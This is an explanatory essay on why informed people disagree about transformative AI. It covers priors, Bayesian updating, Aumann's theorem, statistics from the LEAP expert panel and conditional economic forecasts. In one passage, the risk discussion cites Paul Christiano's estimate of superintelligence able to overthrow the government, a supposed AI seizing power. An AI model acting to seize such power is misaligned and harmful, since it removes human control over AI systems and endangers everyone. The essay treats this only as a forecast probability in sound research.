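# What explains disagreement about transformative AI, if professional field does not

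## The disagreement, and what would count as explaining it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. People who follow the field closely disagree about when it will come, how much it will change and how dangerous it will be. One informed person expects machines to outdo every human expert next year, while another expects this around the middle of the century. Profession does not seem to explain the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic differences among the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Four other possible explanations come up often: prior beliefs about intelligence, experience with the newest models, trust in trend lines, and temperament.

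### When, how much, how dangerous

In late November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that such a loop would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation (Patel, 2026).

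The forecast of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also looks far from Erdil's. Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI", a first form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), at 50% by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. So two people at one company appear to disagree by more than a decade. Part of that gap is only a difference in definitions. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which is a lower bar than Erdil's full automation. He expected full AGI, which can also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is harder to attribute to definitions, since both were estimating the same event.

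A date gives little information about the size of the effects. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, asked its members to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture, and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel puts the Industrial Revolution on the same level as agriculture, so the two higher levels together come to roughly a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2040. These averages don't show how much the experts disagree. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI discovered, the top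 quarter of experts answered more than half and the bottom quarter less than a tenth.

Someone can also expect AGI to arrive late and still expect AI to have enormous effects. In April 2025 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of a company that aims to automate work, expected AGI no earlier than 2045 and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expected the economy to eventually double every year or two, according to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*.

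Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gives a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano's "disaster" and the panel's "catastrophe" are different events, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. But both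 the 50% and the 10% assume fast progress, so disagreement about dates can hardly account for all of the gap.

### The candidate drivers

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing some piece of evidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over transformative AI rests on assumptions that no experiment can settle, including whether intelligence can exist outside biology. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that it could in the 1980s, and someone persuaded by them starts with a low prior for transformative AI. If such priors drive the disagreement, people's answers to abstract questions about minds, asked without mentioning current models, should predict their forecasts, even after they have all seen the same evidence. One weakness of this explanation is that a person may deny that machines can ever understand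 anything and still expect them to do most office work.

If exposure to frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time, explains the disagreement, people with early access should change their minds first, others should follow once they use the same systems, and the gap should shrink as access spreads. Anecdotes already complicate this hypothesis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a reader who uses AI at work every day and told him that superintelligence by 2030 bore no resemblance to what such work shows. Patel answered that he uses the models daily too. Hours of use evidently do not determine which view a person holds. The kind of use might, but allowing for that makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

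Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a measured rate of change will continue. The usual alternative is to use the base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends exponential growth in computing into the 2040s and beyond, while the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve and levels off. Early measurements barely help to choose between them, because a quantity on a standard S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only a tenth below the exponential it started on, and noisy data can easily hide that difference. So if people disagree about AI because they trust trends to different degrees, they should nearly agree about next quarter and diverge as the horizon lengthens. The same people should also split in the same way over trends unrelated to AI.

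Neither habit guarantees an accurate forecast. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle around 72%, while Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. On the other side, the writer Benjamin Todd published figures in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would imply by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concedes that the progress he projected was too slow.

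One proposed explanation is temperament. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google over fears about AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini cite the remark as a sign that the disagreement is not technical. If Hinton is right, personality scores should predict AI forecasts even among people who agree on every technical point, and those who fear AI should also give gloomier forecasts about unrelated dangers such as nuclear war. The effect would probably be stronger for forecasts of danger than of dates, because Hinton's remark concerned hope and fear, and a gloomy person can still believe in long timelines.

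### What "explain" can mean

Someone who says that temperament, or anything else, explains the disagreement may be making any of three claims. One is the statistical claim that people who share the trait give forecasts that are closer together than forecasts in general. A trait that correlates with forecasts at 0.5 accounts for a quarter of their variance (0.5 squared). Panels and attitude surveys provide this kind of explanation. Conditional forecasts, in which people forecast one thing assuming that another has happened, also show how much of the disagreement comes from each step of an argument. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate disagreement about AI's pace from disagreement about its effects.

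*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) shows both the use and the limits of statistical explanation. The AI experts surveyed held two distinct outlooks, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent", which correlated strongly with when they want AGI developed and how controllable they think AI systems are. Experts who had never heard of terms from the AI safety literature were also notably less worried. The paper suggests that some of the skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but people who already regard AI as a tool have little reason to read about losing control of it, which would produce the same correlation.

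Another kind of claim is about the reasons people give for their views. Transcripts and rationales, the written explanations that accompany forecasts, contain many of these reasons, and Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of such text. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments into chains of premises. For instance, two speakers argue that if the danger is centuries away, people now can do little about it and later generations will be better placed to act, so present harms should take priority. Laying out the premises helps a critic find one to dispute, but it doesn't establish that the speakers reached their conclusion that way.

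The strongest claim is causal, meaning that the person would believe something else if the factor had been different. An experiment could test this directly. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of skeptics, give them a month with a frontier model, and then compare the forecasts of both halves. The closest common substitute is to survey the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may help to distinguish real changes in belief from noise. They still can't isolate the cause of a change, because a new model arrives together with headlines and colleagues' opinions, among other things.

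A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute, so it links reasons to causes. Suppose a forecaster defends a late date by citing a shortage of training data, then learns that the shortage is over and keeps the date. The shortage was a reason the forecaster gave, but it was not a crux. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views work together under agreed rules to find out which of their reasons are cruxes, which brings them closer to causes than a transcript can. Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not by itself explain the disagreement in any of the three senses, because it shows who was right, and people can be right for poor reasons. Hinton's comment about depression is unusual because it is a person's own report of a cause. People are unreliable judges of where their beliefs come from, so the comment is a lead to follow up with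 measurements.

### Two priors and one piece of evidence

Probability theory gives a way to tell a difference in priors from a difference in how people read evidence. Take a skeptic who gives some claim about AI a probability of 1% and an agnostic who gives it 50%. Both then see a result that is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. That factor of ten is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

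odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The skeptic begins at odds of 1 to 99 and moves to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The agnostic begins at even odds and moves to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Each further result of the same strength multiplies both people's odds by 10 again, provided the results are independent of one another given whether the claim is true or false.

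| Results seen | Skeptic | Agnostic | Gap in percentage points | Agnostic's odds divided by skeptic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 | 99 |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 82 | 99 |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 49 | 99 |
| 3 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 | 99 |

The last column never changes, because each result multiplies both people's odds by the same number and the number cancels. But the gap in percentage points widens after the first result, so an observer watching only the percentages might conclude that the evidence had polarized two people who read it identically. Their beliefs eventually converge, with the skeptic always about two results behind.

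The gap grows if they read the result differently. Suppose the agnostic still thinks the result is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, but the skeptic thinks the test was easy to pass either way. The skeptic then assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 1%, and the ratio between their odds rises from 99 to 990. Different readings can even divide people who agreed at first. If two people both start at 20%, and one uses a ratio of ten while the other uses a ratio of one, they end at 71% and 20%. Something like this happens with real measurements. METR (2025), an organization that tests AI capabilities, observed that even as measurements of AI's ability to do AI research improve, experts still disagree considerably about what those measurements imply.

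We therefore can't tell from a single forecast which kind of difference explains a disagreement. Someone who forecasts 9% may be a skeptic who found the evidence strongly in favor, or an agnostic who read the same evidence as ten to one against. Comparing two people's forecasts before and after they receive the same news can help distinguish these cases. If the ratio between their odds stays the same, their priors differ. If the ratio changes, they interpreted the news differently or one of them has other information.

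The same arithmetic applies to the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20%, which is odds of 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's "over 50%" is odds of better than even. If Kokotajlo's figure is only a little over 50%, his odds are about four to nine times Erdil's. One result like the skeptic's would be enough to produce that difference if one of them found it convincing and the other found it meaningless.

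### Why talking does not settle it

According to a famous argument, honest reasoners should not be able to keep disagreeing like this. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event (their probabilities after seeing the evidence) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

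A setup from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows how the agreement comes about. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Bob learns only whether it is 4. Suppose the number is 1. Ann announces one half. Bob learns nothing from this, since she would have said the same for any number. He can rule out only 4, so he announces one third. Ann already knew that the number was not 4, but now both know that she knows it, because Bob would have been certain if it were 4. Ann repeats one half. With 4 excluded, she would have announced zero if the number were 3, so Bob can tell that it is 1 or 2. He moves to one half as well, and they agree without either having shown the other any evidence.

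At the start of that exchange, each already knew the other's probability, but they did not have common knowledge of both, a condition that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* calls strong. Forecasters on a podcast rarely meet it. They publish numbers for events they define differently, and a listener who suspects a forecaster's motives learns little from the number anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, whom Fisher and Severini quote, has sorted pessimists about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists".

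The assumption of a shared prior is the larger obstacle. *The Complexity of Agreement* notes that everyone who hears the theorem thinks of ways real people escape it, but that a common prior would rule out several of these, because it would also fix how much weight each possible piece of evidence deserves. So the skeptic and the agnostic who disagreed about an easy test had different priors after all, over a wider set of claims than the one they were arguing about. Logic doesn't require a follower of Searle and a follower of Kurzweil to start with the same prior. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the theorem doesn't state, such as that both parties commonly know which prior they share and that each updates by Bayes' rule. Someone whose forecasts follow their mood doesn't meet the last assumption.

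Exposure differs from the other three drivers because experience with a model is evidence, and candid talk should pass that evidence on between people who otherwise meet Aumann's conditions, much as Ann conveyed what she knew to Bob by repeating "one half". If differences in experience explained all the disagreement, long conversations between well-informed people should remove most of it. Erdil and Kokotajlo talked for well over an hour and agreed on more than Patel had expected, but their main disagreement was still over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

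## Expert panels: how little professional field predicts

To learn whether a disagreement between two forecasters is typical of people with their backgrounds, researchers have to ask many people the same questions and compare the answers by group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this with AI experts from four professional groups. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it monthly for at least three years. The finding that profession barely matters comes from the first three rounds, or waves, which Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025.

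### Who answers, and what they answer

By then 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, so it invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who publish on AI or belong to a standing panel of leading US economists, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. It also let invitees recommend others. For comparison, it recruited 60 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken part in its earlier studies.

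An expert who completes every LEAP survey earns $2,000 a year and a superforecaster earns $1,000, while members of the public get $8 per survey. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, scored so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Earlier surveys of AI experts mostly paid the same amount regardless of accuracy. Each LEAP survey has five or six questions, with background data and a rule for deciding the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

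Panelists give a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, they usually give three numbers, which are the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For example, panelists forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median expert's middle number was 18%.

### Disagreement and doubt

Those three numbers make it possible to separate two reasons why a set of forecasts covers a wide range. Experts may disagree with one another, and each expert may also be unsure. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's numbers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of the result:

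total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of the forecasters' means

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance is 10 squared, or 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from the experts' disagreement and half from their own uncertainty.

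The real panel was very close to this. Disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation and uncertainty within forecasters for 49%. On the question about work hours, for example, a quarter of experts gave a middle estimate of 9% or lower and a quarter gave 30% or higher. The median expert's own lower and upper estimates were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's range was about as wide as the spread between experts.

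The split varies by question. Disagreement made up 59% of the variation in forecasts of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, but 47% for the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars that year. It also depends on the shape of the fitted distributions, because it is hard to infer from three numbers how likely a person thinks extreme outcomes are. Differences in priors, exposure, trust in trends or temperament can explain why central forecasts differ, but roughly half of the spread would remain even if every expert gave the same central forecast.

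### Comparing the professions

To compare the professions, Murphy and colleagues used 14 questions on which one direction clearly meant more AI progress. Most covered several dates and several of the three numbers, so the 14 questions produced 68 forecasts. Four professions form six pairs, which gives 408 comparisons (68 × 6). Each tested whether one profession's answers tended to rank above the other's. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 32 comparisons (7.8%), meaning that a difference that large would appear less than one time in 20 if the two professions held the same views.

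Murphy and colleagues regard 32 significant differences in 408 comparisons as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20, or 5% of 408. If the comparisons were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √(408 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.4, so 32 would be 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chance would produce a count that high only about one time in a hundred, which suggests that some small differences are real.

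But the comparisons are far from independent. An economist who gives a high number for self-driving cars in 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too. If the data contain only one independent comparison per question and pair of professions, 84 in total, the standard deviation of the significant share is 2.4 percentage points. The observed 7.8% is then unremarkable, at only 1.2 standard deviations above the 5% expected by chance.

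A more serious worry is that the groups are small, so the tests could have missed real differences. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. With 60 people in each of two groups, and forecasts measured in units of their standard deviation within a group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

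√(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 0.18

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error here is 0.18 standard deviations, so that difference is roughly half a standard deviation. The tests could easily miss a smaller difference on a single question, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroup comparisons have less statistical power.

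However, a difference of half a standard deviation explains very little disagreement. Let the averages of two equally large groups lie *d* standard deviations apart. Each average is then *d*/2 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is *d*²/4, while the variance within each group is 1. The share of the variance that group membership explains is

(*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4) = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

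For *d* = 0.5 this is 0.25/4.25, or about 6%. The table gives approximate values for other differences, assuming normally distributed forecasts and 60 people per group.

| Difference between two professions (standard deviations) | Chance that one comparison detects it | Share of disagreement it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 6% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 20% |
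| 2 | nearly 100% | 50% |

For profession to explain half of the disagreement between two groups, their averages would have to be two standard deviations apart, a gap the panel would almost certainly notice. The same argument applies to four professions. If no two averages are more than half a standard deviation apart, the variance between groups can't exceed 0.25/4, regardless of the number of groups, so profession explains at most about 6% of the disagreement. Since disagreement is only 51% of the total variation, that is about 3% of the total.

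The number of significant results also roughly indicates the typical size of the differences. If every pair of professions differed by half a standard deviation on every question, about 78% of the comparisons, or nearly 320, should have been significant. The actual rate was 7.8%, close to what a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would produce. Dependence between the comparisons makes this estimate noisy but doesn't change the expected number of significant results. Professions could still differ greatly on one or two questions, but not on most of them.

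Nearly all of the disagreement is between people in the same profession. In the second wave, for example, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. Another quarter gave 30% or less. As groups, the four professions gave largely similar answers.

### Superforecasters and the public

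Superforecasters were also hard to tell apart from experts. The two groups did not differ significantly on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Some of the differences were large, though. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in only 25% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, while superforecasters expected 45%.

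Members of the public differed more from the experts. They expected significantly less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and significantly more on 21%, with no significant difference on 9%. The median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist in 10% of work hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the experts.

These counts exaggerate the distance between the groups, because with more than a thousand members of the public, even a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is usually significant. Murphy and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on sample size. In random pairs of one expert and one member of the public, the expert expects faster progress about 58% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. For normally distributed forecasts, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and group membership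 would explain about 2% of the variance if the groups were equally large. So knowing that someone is an AI expert doesn't help much in guessing their forecast either, at least on an average question.

Published summaries of later waves compare experts with these other groups but give no figures by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the November and December 2025 wave, again describes experts' and superforecasters' forecasts as similar on most questions. The median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86, but the difference was not significant.

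According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in spring 2026 expected an AI model to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. In the next wave, the institute reported, experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. That summer, the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reported that experts and superforecasters again gave the same median, about $450, for how much chatbot users would demand to give up AI for a month. The public therefore remains the outlier on several questions, but the evidence on professions still comes from the first three waves.

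### Who is missing from the panel

Perhaps the professions look alike because only certain members of each joined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys, and it may affect LEAP too. Excluding referrals, the institute recruited from a list of roughly 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. In industry, the rate was about 3.5%. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, has long taken an interest in AI risk. People with ties to it made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and only 8% of respondents.

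Murphy and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to members of underrepresented groups, and the overall results hardly changed, which is reassuring about effective altruism in particular. But weighting can correct only for measured traits, and the 408 comparisons between professions used unweighted answers.

The choice of economists may matter more. Many of LEAP's economists study AI or attend conferences about it, so they share interests and information with the computer scientists. Economists who never think about AI might give quite different answers. If so, the answers would depend on familiarity with AI, and profession would only be a rough indicator of that familiarity. LEAP invited too few experts unfamiliar with AI to test this. But its panel is roughly the right one for studying disagreement among people who follow AI closely.

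The comparisons also exclude forecasts of employment, since it is unclear whether more progress would mean more jobs or fewer. Economists are known as skeptics largely because of their views about economic effects, so the analysis left out one of the areas where a difference was most likely to appear. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham that sorts forecasts of AI's economic impact into those of "AI Insiders" and those of "Economists and Institutionalists". The two groups have disagreed for years, and the article suggests that their starting beliefs may be the reason. This doesn't contradict LEAP, because the chart concerns a narrower topic and "insider" is not a profession. Many of LEAP's computer scientists work at universities and have no connection to a frontier lab.

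The four categories may also be too broad. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, two general and one devoted to human-level AI. The conference people attended had a significant effect on every forecast, and those at the human-level AI conference expected earlier dates with less uncertainty. LEAP would put most of these people into one or two categories. It also assigns people by their current employer, so a computer scientist who moves to an AI company counts as industry.

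Finer categories, such as attendance at a conference on human-level AI, would probably explain more of the disagreement. But people who already expect human-level AI are more likely to attend, so attendance may mostly reflect what they believed beforehand. Such a category predicts forecasts well but doesn't explain where the beliefs came from. The 2018 result is another reason to look beyond profession, since AI researchers disagreed among themselves.

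### The scenario question

One LEAP question caused a dispute about what the panel had measured. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

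The blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) why the two numbers differ. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. This expert expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so this expert's best answer is 35%. We can also work backwards from the experts' average answer of 23%. If they expected the panel to behave like this and read the question correctly, their answer implies that they gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance. If they misread the question as asking for a probability, it implies a 23% chance. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and we can't tell from the average how many others did. The public's average answer was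 higher than the experts', at 26%, although the public expected less progress on most other questions. Confusion about the wording could be one reason.

The institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, within about a month. It defended the choice of question, partly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, while a panel vote gives a definite result to score. It also argued that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what they expect colleagues to say. titotal answered that one number can't separate the two, and recommended also asking for a plain probability. Both sides agreed that the error affected one of the 18 questions and did not change the main findings.

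An earlier post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that make coffee and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours. Panelists had no option for stagnation, so the descriptions might have nudged them toward expecting more progress. One of LEAP's researchers replied that slower outcomes would still match the slow scenario best, and that some panelists thought this scenario had already arrived.

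The post also describes how strongly wording can affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events beside the question. LEAP's researcher considered this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities. Even so, no difference between professions in LEAP is nearly that large.

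The dispute hardly matters for the comparison between professions. Everyone answered the same question, and the rapid scenario accounts for one of the 68 forecasts, or six of the 408 comparisons. Without those six, between 6.5% and 8.0% of comparisons would show significant differences, depending on how many of the six did. At most, confusion added noise to the answers and made a real difference harder to detect.

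### The heads of AI companies

The dispute matters more for the gap between the panel and the leaders of AI companies, because Murphy and colleagues used the 23% to show that experts expect slower progress than the leaders do. Other forecasts also support that conclusion. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the panel put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 20 years.

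The leaders don't all agree, either. Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

There is a similar gap over danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Amodei as estimating a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It contrasts this with the panel's 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, a lower threshold than extinction, so the different definitions make the gap look smaller than it is.

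Incentives are an obvious explanation for the gap between company leaders and LEAP's panelists. A chief executive who says that AGI is near may find it easier to raise money and hire researchers, and loses little if the prediction is wrong, whereas LEAP pays its panelists for accuracy. One panelist dismissed optimistic claims about mathematics as coming from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". But people who already expected AGI soon were also more likely to found or join AI companies, and those companies' leaders see new models before anyone else does. Either could produce the same gap. Amodei's estimate of the danger fits the incentive explanation less well, although warning that a product is powerful also advertises it.

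If money or early access affects people's forecasts, employees of the leading companies should lean the same way as their bosses, since many of them have both. LEAP's industry group did not differ noticeably from the other professions, but only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A test comparing 20 people with 60 others will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the forecasts of these companies' employees could differ considerably from those of other experts and the difference could still go undetected.

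Incentives also don't guarantee that a forecast is wrong. Todd found that over 18 months company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts expected too little progress.

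## Conditional forecasts: disagreement about AI progress or about its effects

Two people can disagree about the future economy because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Their overall forecasts don't show which. Suppose two people both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year without rapid AI progress and by 4% with it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 30%. Their overall forecasts are

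0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%

Now take two people who agree that rapid progress has a 20% chance and that growth will be 2% without it. If progress is rapid, one expects growth of 3% and the other expects 8%:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%

The first pair disagree only about AI progress, and the second pair only about its effects. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to ask for conditional forecasts as well as overall ones. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026, and concluded that most of the disagreement among experts is about effects.

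### The survey and its main numbers

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. Most of the economists study AI, growth or technology, and just two came from a separate list of famous economists such as Nobel laureates.

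Like LEAP, the survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

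Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability, the slow one 39% and the rapid one 14%. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. The other groups' averages for the rapid scenario were similar, from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public.

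The median economist expected considerable progress but still forecast growth of 2.5% a year for both 2030 and 2050, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. The table gives median forecasts for 2050.

| Outcome in 2050 | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
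| Unemployment rate | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Growth of 3.5% would be a large change. Karger and colleagues calculate that if growth rose toward that rate, the economy in 2050 would be about 25% larger than in the overall forecast. But the United States grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973, at about 4.1% a year, and some writers on transformative AI discuss growth of 30%.

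This survey partly covers employment, which LEAP's comparison of professions left out. If progress is rapid, AI experts expect workers to receive 40% of national income in 2050, down from about 55% in 2025, while economists expect 45%. AI experts also expect more unemployment than economists do. They forecast faster growth but a lower income for the median household, which makes sense if more of the gains go to the owners of capital.

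These differences are uncertain, since only about 40 to 50 AI experts answered each question. The 95% confidence interval for the median unemployment forecast runs from 5% to 8% among economists and from 5.6% to 10% among AI experts. AI experts also disagree a great deal with one another. The middle half of their forecasts for growth in 2050 after rapid progress runs from 3.1% to 10%.

### Why capable AI might change the economy slowly

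In their written explanations, economists most often attributed modest growth to the slow and uneven diffusion of AI through the economy. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists who publish their own forecasts make similar assumptions. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a review of such work, notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the delay for electricity at about 30 years. Goldman Sachs assumed that a productivity boom begins about 20 years after a breakthrough, once around half of businesses have adopted the technology.

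Some of the delay is physical. Karger and colleagues report that economists expect power plants, data centers and factories to take years to build, and chips may be scarce in the meantime. A company that adopts AI may also spend years retraining staff and redesigning its work, and national accounts mostly don't count the results as an asset. Measured productivity can therefore look poor at first and rise later, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

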